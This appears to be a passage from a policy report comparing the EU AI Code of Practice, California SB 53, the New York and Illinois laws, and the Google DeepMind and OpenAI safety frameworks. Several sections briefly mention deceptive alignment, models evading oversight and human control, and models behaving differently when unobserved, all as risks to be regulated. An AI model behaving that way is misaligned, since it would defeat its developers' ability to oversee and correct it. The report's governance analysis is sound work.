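The AI Office chose independent experts to lead the drafting. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, their three drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. The Act's deadline was 2 May. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, and 354 and 336 responses to surveys on the first two drafts.

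The third draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security, while the final chapter has ten. Some of the cuts matched industry requests. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry position paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to an early assessment of each model, due four weeks after the company notified the Commission of it. The paper argued that a company would usually have to submit the assessment before training was complete, when it would be misleading. The final text does not include this assessment.

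| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | The company compares the risks with its criteria "to inform the decision" | The company proceeds only if it determines that the risks are acceptable |
| What the company justifies | Its decision to put the model on the market | Why the model's risks are acceptable, with details of safety margins |
| Early assessment of each model | Due four weeks after notification | None |
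| Outside assessment | Independent risk assessments, including model evaluations | Independent model evaluations |
| Protection of unreleased weights | At least RAND's security level 3, or an equivalent | A goal that the company sets, covering non-state attackers and insiders |

The final commitment on release is stronger than the draft's. Under the draft, a company could make the comparison, find the risk too high and treat that as one consideration among several. The final commitment bases the decision on that finding. It also requires the justification to address the risks specifically. A company asked only to justify its decision to release could point to the model's benefits or to competitors' products.

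The practical change was probably smaller than these sentences suggest, because the draft put its details into separate measures. In METR's template, which is based mainly on the third draft, the company proceeds only if risk is acceptable. The template also includes safety margins and triggers for reassessment. The drafters therefore seem to have moved an existing rule into the commitment itself, where it is harder to overlook, rather than adding a new one in the last months.

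Two of the cuts weakened outside scrutiny. Without the early assessment, the AI Office can see a company's general framework in advance, but may not see the company's argument about a particular model until the day of release. And an evaluator who tests a model's abilities has a narrower job than one who assesses its risks, because a risk assessor could also question the company's scenarios and its view of its safeguards.

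The security rule no longer uses an external standard, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. But Samwald and colleagues kept a minimum requirement that the company aim to protect against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

The rule for similar models appears to have widened between the draft Code and the final text. METR's template for the draft describes "safely derived models", which a company makes by slightly modifying a model it has already assessed. When METR (2025) updated the template in August to follow the final text, it replaced these with "similarly safe or safer models", which do not have to be derived from the reference model.

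### The drafters' defence and their critics

The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs defended it in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and called the result "the best framework of its kind in the world". They also described it as one part of a wider system that the Commission still had to build. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure frontier models.

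Industry critics thought the Code demanded too much. The position paper on the third draft argued that outside assessment should be optional, because the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing and few outsiders are qualified to assess these risks. It also argued for removing manipulation from the compulsory list of risks, since how well a model can manipulate people depends heavily on the product built around it. The drafters kept both requirements, but allowed for the shortage of evaluators through the exception for companies that search and find nobody. After publication, IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quoted a representative of the Computer & Communications Industry Association who still found the text too prescriptive and broader than the Act.

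Some lawyers had nearly the opposite complaint. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* found that the drafters had cut back the detail on risk frameworks in favor of general principles, which left companies unsure what to include. Both criticisms have some basis. The chapter prescribes many steps and documents but gives little guidance on what makes a tier good or a margin adequate. In METR's template, for example, the sample tier for harmful manipulation carries a note that the definition is vague and that the company should make it more specific.

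Civil society groups objected to the choice of risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, complained that the draft's selected risks left out the Act's examples concerning discrimination and privacy. The final text lists these as examples that companies must consider, but not among the four compulsory risks. A company that concludes they are not systemic for its model therefore does not have to set acceptance criteria for them. *EU AI Act*, comments from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, also criticised the selection but praised the draft's acceptance criteria for making the process behind release decisions more transparent.

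In a letter quoted by IAPP, members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss, complained that nobody had consulted the Parliament on significant late changes to the draft Code, while most providers had reportedly received the full text. They also thought the Code narrowed the scope of the Act.

The chairs and vice-chairs were worried about how the Commission would use the chapter. They wanted it to review the text regularly, for example every two years, and to create a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. They feared that the 10²⁵ threshold would soon cover hundreds of models instead of the few they had written the rules for. Above all, they asked for more staff, with 100 in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They warned that the existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.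 A company can release a model without anyone's approval, so the Model Report's value as a check depends heavily on whether the AI Office has people who can find the weak points in the report's argument.

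## What California's SB 53 requires, and what it leaves to the developer

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report publicly on each new frontier model. The developer chooses what to promise in the framework, and the act does not bar a release because the argument for the model's safety is weak or missing. A company that signs the EU Code must decide that a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it and send its reasons to a regulator, but SB 53 requires neither step.

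### Who and what the law covers

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore train a model as capable as any other and have to produce only a short report. The act's fines also apply only to large developers.

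The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
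- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the EU Code's list of compulsory risks and omits large-scale manipulation. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, so it may not cover an attack that a criminal directs step by step. It may also not cover thousands of separate frauds, because no single one is large enough. The act also excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

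SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifies how severe the harm must be but, unlike Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, gives no figure for how likely it must be. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is "material".

### What a framework must describe

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The most important for release decisions are:

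- **Thresholds:** how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.
- **Mitigations:** how it applies safeguards based on the results of those assessments.
- **Review:** how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company.

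The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, national and international standards, updates to the framework, security for unreleased weights, responses to safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

The review item is the closest the statute comes to requiring a safety justification. A developer could satisfy it by explaining that a committee reads the test results and a description of the safeguards before every launch, without requiring the committee to find the safeguards adequate.

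Shortly before the final votes, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), advised legislators that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers would only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

### How the state enforces a company's own promises

A large developer must publish its framework and "comply with" it. The duty to comply is the main advance on the Seoul commitments, because California's attorney general can sue a company that ignores its framework.

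The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification, and it is unclear which version binds the developer in the meantime. A developer could perhaps change a rule, release a model under the new one and publish its justification weeks later. The EU Code's two-week rule makes this harder, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

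A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model. The summary of results doesn't have to include an argument that the model is safe. For example, a developer could report that its model solved 42% of a set of biology tasks without explaining why 42% is safe.

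Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential. They can cover models that the developer never releases, while the EU's Model Reports might not.

Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the act protects them from retaliation.

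Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual sales. The EU can fine a company of that size €15 million.

What SB 53 requires of the developer in the earlier worked example depends heavily on the wording of its framework. Its model scored 42%, later elicitation might add 15 points, and the developer has not built the safeguards. Here are three clauses it might have written, and their effects.

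| Clause in the framework | May the developer release the model without safeguards? |
|---|---|
| Safeguards apply to any model that scores 50% or more. | Yes |
| The company adds 15 points to every score, and safeguards apply if the total is 50% or more. | No. The total is 57%, so a release would break the framework and could cost up to $1 million. |
| The company considers possible capability gains, as appropriate, when it decides on safeguards. | Yes, provided someone considered them |

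The model is equally dangerous in all three cases.

### Who carries the burden of proof

SB 53 has no rule for inconclusive evidence. A release can go ahead unless doubt is a reason to wait under the developer's own framework. The statute is therefore rule-in by default, meaning the developer does not have to rule out danger before release. It must publish a report on every new frontier model, including those below its own thresholds, but the report does not have to justify the release.

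Under SB 53, the developer decides what risk is acceptable, and no one outside the company has to agree. The public sees more than under the EU Code, because developers must publish their framework and a summary of each model's risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

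If a developer chooses to promise in its framework that it will justify a model's safety, SB 53 makes that promise legally binding. A developer that makes no such promise can omit the justification without breaking the law.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scored the act against a set of governance principles and rated it "vague" on safety, partly because the act does not prohibit any deployment. It concluded that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That fairly describes the safety standard but understates the duty to comply, because a company can be fined for not carrying out an intention it discloses in its framework.

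### From SB 1047 to a disclosure law

A year earlier, California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer could not release a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

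Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing such harm, keep records that would let outsiders replicate the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. An independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year from 2026. A senior executive would also have signed an annual statement for the attorney general, including an assessment of the risk that the company's safety protocol, even if followed, would not prevent critical harm. SB 53 has no equivalent. It requires a company to follow its framework but does not require the framework to be good enough.

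SB 1047 would have changed the answer to the third question, because developers would no longer have had the final word on which risks were acceptable. It still would not have required them to affirmatively justify that a model was safe. An attorney general who sued would presumably have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. An earlier draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (April 2024), came closer to requiring a justification, referring to a "positive safety determination" that a developer could make about its model. The final bill relied instead on reasonable care, a familiar standard in American law. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi reassured readers that under this standard no one would ever have to "prove" anything.

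Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

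SB 53 does little to meet Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047, the earlier bill he vetoed, focused on the largest models. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue test confines the main duties to large companies. So SB 53's lighter duties are a more likely reason it became law than any improvement in its choice of which models to cover.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its June 2025 report concentrated on transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and which developers to cover. The group also wrote that transparency about safety cases "provides clarity into how developers justify decisions around model safety". A rule based on that sentence would have required companies to disclose their safety arguments,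 but not to make sound ones. SB 53 doesn't mention safety cases.

The group also thought disclosure needed outside checks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from the advocacy organization Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a passage that says "transparency alone is insufficient" and calls for independent verification of companies' claims. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, so the company would still have decided what level of risk was acceptable.

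Legislators removed the audits in September 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. The amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) also shows a less noticed change. The earlier version called for a protocol that "describes in specific detail" matters such as the company's testing procedures, but the final version calls for a framework that describes how the company "approaches" them.

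### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change, but after the governor signed it. The bill legislators passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required safeguards against such a risk. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and courts could have ordered a company to comply. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called such obligations "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

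New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, confirms that they removed the ban on deployments that pose an unreasonable risk. It also lists an audit requirement among the removed provisions, but the June 2025 text had no such requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* traces the requirement to the bill as first introduced.

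The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike SB 53, it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements. The office might eventually ask developers to publish their safety arguments, though the act gives it no standard for judging them.

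New York prohibits a large developer from deploying a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a current statement of its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. The developer does not have to make an argument that the model is safe for the release to be lawful.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, brings back the audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law of this kind, after California's and New York's. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must have a framework and hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor may see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and must receive the same fee whatever the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of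 the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements, including that it follow its own framework. Outsiders will therefore learn more about whether companies keep their promises. But the audit does not cover whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer that sets itself a low standard and meets it would probably pass.

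| Bill | Status | Bars unreasonably risky releases? | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes | Annual, from 2026 |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Replaced in March 2026 | Yes | None |
| New York RAISE Act, amended text | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Annual, from 2028 |

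### Does SB 53 reward vague promises?

Critics of SB 53 argue that enforcing whatever companies write gives them a reason to write less. In the worked example, the developer that promised to add 15 points to every score could be fined for forgetting to do so, while it would be almost impossible to show that the one that promised to consider capability gains "as appropriate" had broken its promise. A cautious company lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording, even if the engineers intended to add the 15 points anyway. The legal risk would then fall mainly on the companies that make the clearest commitments.

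Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that regrets a commitment can drop it by publishing an updated policy.

A large developer that published only a page declaring that it has no protocols would probably risk a fine for failing to publish a compliant framework. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and such a page might not count as one. A company that wanted to promise little would be safer writing a full-length document, because the act does not prevent it from setting thresholds so high that no model reaches them, or from listing safeguards that it "may" apply.

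The main argument for the law is that it makes promises harder to abandon quietly. Before 2026, an American developer could skip a test that its framework required, or delete the requirement, and no state law specifically obliged it to tell anyone. Now skipping the test is a violation, claiming to have done it may be another, and employees responsible for the risk have a protected way to report both. A company can still delete the requirement, but if the change is material it must publish the new text with a justification, so journalists, customers and legislators can see the change and object. However, the company makes the initial judgement of what is "material", and even a poor justification satisfies the act.

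The two arguments are compatible, because the law could make companies both more reliable in keeping their promises and more careful about making them. Its overall effect depends on which of these changes is larger. But a $1 million penalty gives a company with billions in revenue little reason either to follow its framework or to weaken it. The publicity of a lawsuit from the attorney general may matter more to such a company than the money.

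The most direct way to test whether SB 53 rewards vagueness would be to compare each company's framework before and after the law, clause by clause. If it does, precise commitments, meaning those with a number, trigger, deadline or named decision-maker that an outsider can check, should be replaced by phrases like "may consider". Finding vague phrases in a current framework would not show that the law caused them, because Stelling and colleagues found plenty in frameworks written before it took effect.

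Even if a company's commitments clearly became vaguer, the cause could be something other than SB 53, such as competition or a change in what the company believes about the risks. Comparing clauses within the same document could help separate these causes. SB 53 does not cover large-scale manipulation, so if a company's commitments on biological weapons became vaguer while those on manipulation stayed precise, the law would be a more likely cause. The EU Code complicates this comparison because it covers both risks and requires measurable thresholds, which gives companies that signed it a reason to stay precise. A company could also keep a detailed voluntary framework and write a separate, less detailed document for legal compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate compliance documents, so a fair comparison has to include every document and establish which one the state can enforce.

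Evidence for the reply would include companies publishing changes with reasons specific enough to dispute, or keeping a burdensome commitment they would otherwise have dropped. The second is hard to observe from outside, although whistleblower reports and internal documents released in a lawsuit might reveal it. The reply would be much weaker if outsiders kept finding unexplained changes and the attorney general did nothing.

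The Illinois audits should provide better evidence from 2028, because auditors will record material deviations from companies' frameworks, including ones that outsiders would otherwise miss. The audits will also make precise promises riskier, since an auditor is more likely than the public to notice a broken one. If companies remove checkable commitments shortly before the first audits, that would strongly support the critics' view.

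## Comparing framework versions at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and both have changed them since. Google has issued three new versions. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU Code. Both companies' newest texts refer repeatedly to "acceptable" and "residual" risk, words that Google did not use in its first version. This vocabulary covers both new duties and existing duties under new names.

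### Google's release rule in four versions

Google published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it in Seoul the following week. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning, with tests designed to give a warning before a model reached a critical level. If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. Google could therefore respond to a warning by testing again and carrying on, as long as it ensured that any model it released with a critical capability had appropriate safeguards.

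This version already uses the term "safety case" in a list of four levels of deployment safeguards. At the second-highest level, Google would use a safety case to set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be, and would deploy the model only after showing that they met it. This comes close to an affirmative safety justification. But Google described the levels as illustrative and had not yet decided which capabilities required which level, so the requirement did not clearly apply to any model.

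Under version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 4 February 2025, every model that reached a critical level for misuse now needed a safety case, and a corporate governance body had to find the case adequate before "general availability". Google DeepMind (2025) called this a more rigorous process. General availability means a public launch for production use without significant restrictions, so Google could release a limited preview before the case was approved. The same version also weakened the promise to pause. If safeguards were insufficient, Google's response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold".

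The phrase "risk acceptance criteria" first appears in version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September. In that version, Google extended the safety case review from general availability to all external deployments, and to large-scale internal use of models that reach a critical level for AI research. The rule for release became firmer, since Google cannot release a model past a critical level until its safety case has been accepted. But Google also removed the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold, and the framework no longer mentions a pause in development.

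Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, appears to be the current one. Google renamed the criteria a "risk acceptance determination" but kept most of the text under that heading. A smaller edit matters more. In version 3.0, Google would accept the risk of a model past a critical level "if, for example," certain conditions held. In version 3.1 it deleted "for example", so the listed conditions are no longer just examples.

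Another edit may have weakened the role of the safety case. Version 3.0 required reviewers to find the safety case itself adequate. Version 3.1 requires them to find the residual risk acceptable, and the safety case "supplements" the assessment they read. Reviewers who thought a safety case was poorly argued would have had to block the release under version 3.0, but under version 3.1 they could perhaps approve it if they had other reasons to believe the risk was low.

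Google's changes to its definition of a safety case are an example of pure relabelling. Version 2.0 defined a safety case as an argument that risks "have been minimised to an appropriate level". Version 3.0 changed the wording to "reduced to an appropriate level", and version 3.1 changed it to "reduced to an acceptable level". In all three versions, Google decides what level is appropriate or acceptable.

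### The default for models below every threshold

Most models a company releases will be below its critical levels, so the rule for those models matters at least as much as the safety case. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches none of Google's thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". Google's reason is that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Version 3.0 set the same default in nearly the same words.

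Before the default applies, Google has to assess each new frontier model against its thresholds. It does this before the first external deployment, with tools and extra computing power that attackers might also use. The conclusion follows if the assessment is good and the thresholds are in the right place, but Google doesn't promise to argue for either assumption when it releases a model. In the earlier worked example, it would report that the model scored below 50% but would not have to explain why such a score is safe.

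In version 2.0, Google wrote that it had chosen conservative thresholds and that "it is not clear to what extent CCLs might translate to harm". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit that caveat, although their default depends on the link between thresholds and harm.

Version 2.0 also described two safety cases that developers should make for deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. One was an argument that the model had not reached the threshold and was therefore incapable of substantial harm, which is the kind of safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for weak models. Google said it expected to make this case in future, and only for this risk. It dropped the idea in version 3.0, under which a model below the threshold needs no safety case for any risk.

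As a signatory of the EU Code, Google must still give the AI Office a written justification for every model in the Act's systemic-risk category, including those below the thresholds in Google's framework. The framework would let Google merely restate the default as its justification, but the AI Office might not accept that as the "detailed justification" the Code requires.

Version 3.1 is also unclear about cases where Google can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. The default applies when the assessment "indicates" that no threshold has been reached, and the stricter rules apply when it "indicates" that one has, but no rule covers an assessment that indicates neither.

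The closest thing to one is the alert threshold, a lower score at which Google considers that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the developer in the worked example used Google's rules and set its alert threshold at 35%. Its model scored 42%, which is above the threshold. Under version 1.0, the developer would then have paused or taken further precautions, such as running a more precise test. Under version 3.1, it studies how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. If it concludes that the model is still below 50%, by default it may release the model without a safety case, even though later elicitation might add 15 points and take the score above 50%.

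The response plan may also be to move the alert threshold, if Google judges that the model's risks are acceptable and its capabilities are still far from the critical level. This is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but a company that moved the threshold after every alert would gradually lose its safety margin.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework has two further exceptions. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if reviewers would find the risk acceptable even for a model that had passed a threshold. An updated version of a released model needs a new assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier justification. Under version 3.0, a material gain in capability was enough to require one.

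### When other companies' models set the standard

When a model passes a critical level for misuse, Google decides whether the residual risk is acceptable by weighing factors such as how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before. It also considers the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' public models. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

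A fair argument supports this. Someone who can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model gains little from a second one. Strict safeguards on the second model would burden its ordinary users and protect almost nobody.

However, the comparison measures how much one release adds to the existing risk, which may already be too high. If three companies each release a model because the other two already have, each can correctly say that it added little. Stelling and colleagues warned that relative standards could sink across the whole field in this way. The comparison also works only if the existing model is a full substitute for the new one, but the new one may be easier to use or reach many more people.

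Google widened the role of this comparison over time. In version 2.0, it affected only the recommended security for model weights, and the other models had to have "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, Google extended the comparison to deployment safeguards and removed the condition about the other models' record. For security, it is now enough that comparable public models have weaker protection. Google does not list the comparison among the considerations for deploying models that could automate AI research or evade oversight.

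### Numbers that disappeared

Google's thresholds changed along with its release rule, and several of them lost the figures that an outsider could have checked.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Google tests | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Before a new model's first external deployment, then after material gains |
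| Threshold for speeding up AI research | For example, algorithmic progress three times as fast | For example, AI progress twice as fast as in 2020–2024 | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Threshold for help with severe cyberattacks | An amateur can carry them out | Costs fall by a factor of ten or more | Enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

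The change in the first row is probably an improvement, because it ties testing to the moment of release. The other two are harder to judge. A threshold based on expected harm is closer to what people care about than one based on an attacker's costs. But Google has to estimate the harm with its own model of how attacks happen, and nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation from the published text. The AI research figures were only examples, but they gave readers some idea of what Google meant by "substantially".

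### Tracked levels, and one rule that hardly changed its words

The main addition in version 3.1 is a set of lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause "significant" but not "severe" harm. The two so far cover CBRN weapons and what Google calls stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches either needs a residual risk assessment, and reviewers must accept the result before external deployment, but it doesn't need a safety case.

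A model reaches the second tracked level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This rule-out wording about control predates 2026, and almost the same sentence appears in versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 3.0, however, Google called the section "illustrative only" and attached no acceptance criteria to it. One of the most important changes in version 3.1 is that the level now has consequences, including periodic assessments that also cover high-risk uses inside the company.

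Under the rule, Google must still decide whether the model has the abilities in question, and the framework does not specify what to assume when the evidence is unclear. Google may also accept the risk without extra safeguards if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. That judgment would require good evidence about how the model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed.

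An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and tighter security. It found the new governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement. The governance section is a single paragraph and names no committee, whereas version 2.0 named three councils that might approve Google's response plans.

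The following table compares Google's first version with its current one.

| Question | Version 1.0, May 2024 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What if the evidence is inconclusive? | An alarm leads to a pause or further precautions, such as more precise tests | An alarm leads to analysis and a response plan. Doubt about human control counts against the model at one tracked level | Substance: weaker on misuse, stronger on loss of control |
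| 2. Which releases need a justification? | None for certain. A safety case is one option | A safety case past a critical level, a residual risk assessment past a tracked level, neither below them | Substance: stronger, mainly since version 2.0 |
| 3. Who decides what is acceptable? | Google | Google, which for misuse may take competitors' models into account | "Risk acceptance" is relabelling. The comparison is substance, and weaker |
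| 4. Who must be persuaded, and who sees the argument? | No named reviewer, and no promise to publish | An unnamed internal reviewer, and no promise to publish | Substance: review is now compulsory past a threshold, but still internal |
| 5. What if the case fails? | A pause, or other protocols | No external deployment. No mention of pausing development | Substance: firmer on release, weaker on development |

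### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. As METR quotes it, OpenAI rated each category of risk from "low" to "critical". According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company was to test models at least every time their effective training compute doubled, and to score them before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop one further only if that score was "high" or lower. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi approved of the separate thresholds for deployment and further training. The Forum summary's author withdrew most of an initially favourable verdict and hoped that OpenAI would lower its thresholds.

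This rule was demanding in one way, because OpenAI had to determine how much risk remained after safeguards, using a scale it had described in advance. More than a year later, just before the Paris summit, OpenAI presented the same framework in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) as progress on its promises at Seoul and at the earlier Bletchley summit.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

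The two versions have similar rules for releases. Both let OpenAI release a dangerous model once safeguards have reduced its risk enough, and in both OpenAI decides what is enough. The 2023 version named and described the level that the remaining risk had to reach, while the 2025 version's "sufficiently minimized" has no fixed meaning. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change. This provision resembles Google's comparison with public models.

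### A second document for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its approach to specific legal duties. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks, so the company now has two documents in force. The new one serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary that signatories of the EU Code may have to publish. Presumably, California can therefore hold OpenAI to what the new document contains, but would find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. The AI Office receives a fuller version than the public does.

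Under the new document, OpenAI may deploy a model if its residual risk is acceptable after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". If the risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. For each model the document covers, OpenAI records "why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

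OpenAI's wording is very close to Measure 7.2 of the EU Code, but it omits the word "detailed" and does not require the justification to explain the safety margins. The Code also requires an account of any outside influence on the decision, while OpenAI mentions advice from its Safety Advisory Group and from external experts "as available and appropriate". These omissions matter little in the EU because OpenAI has signed the full Code.

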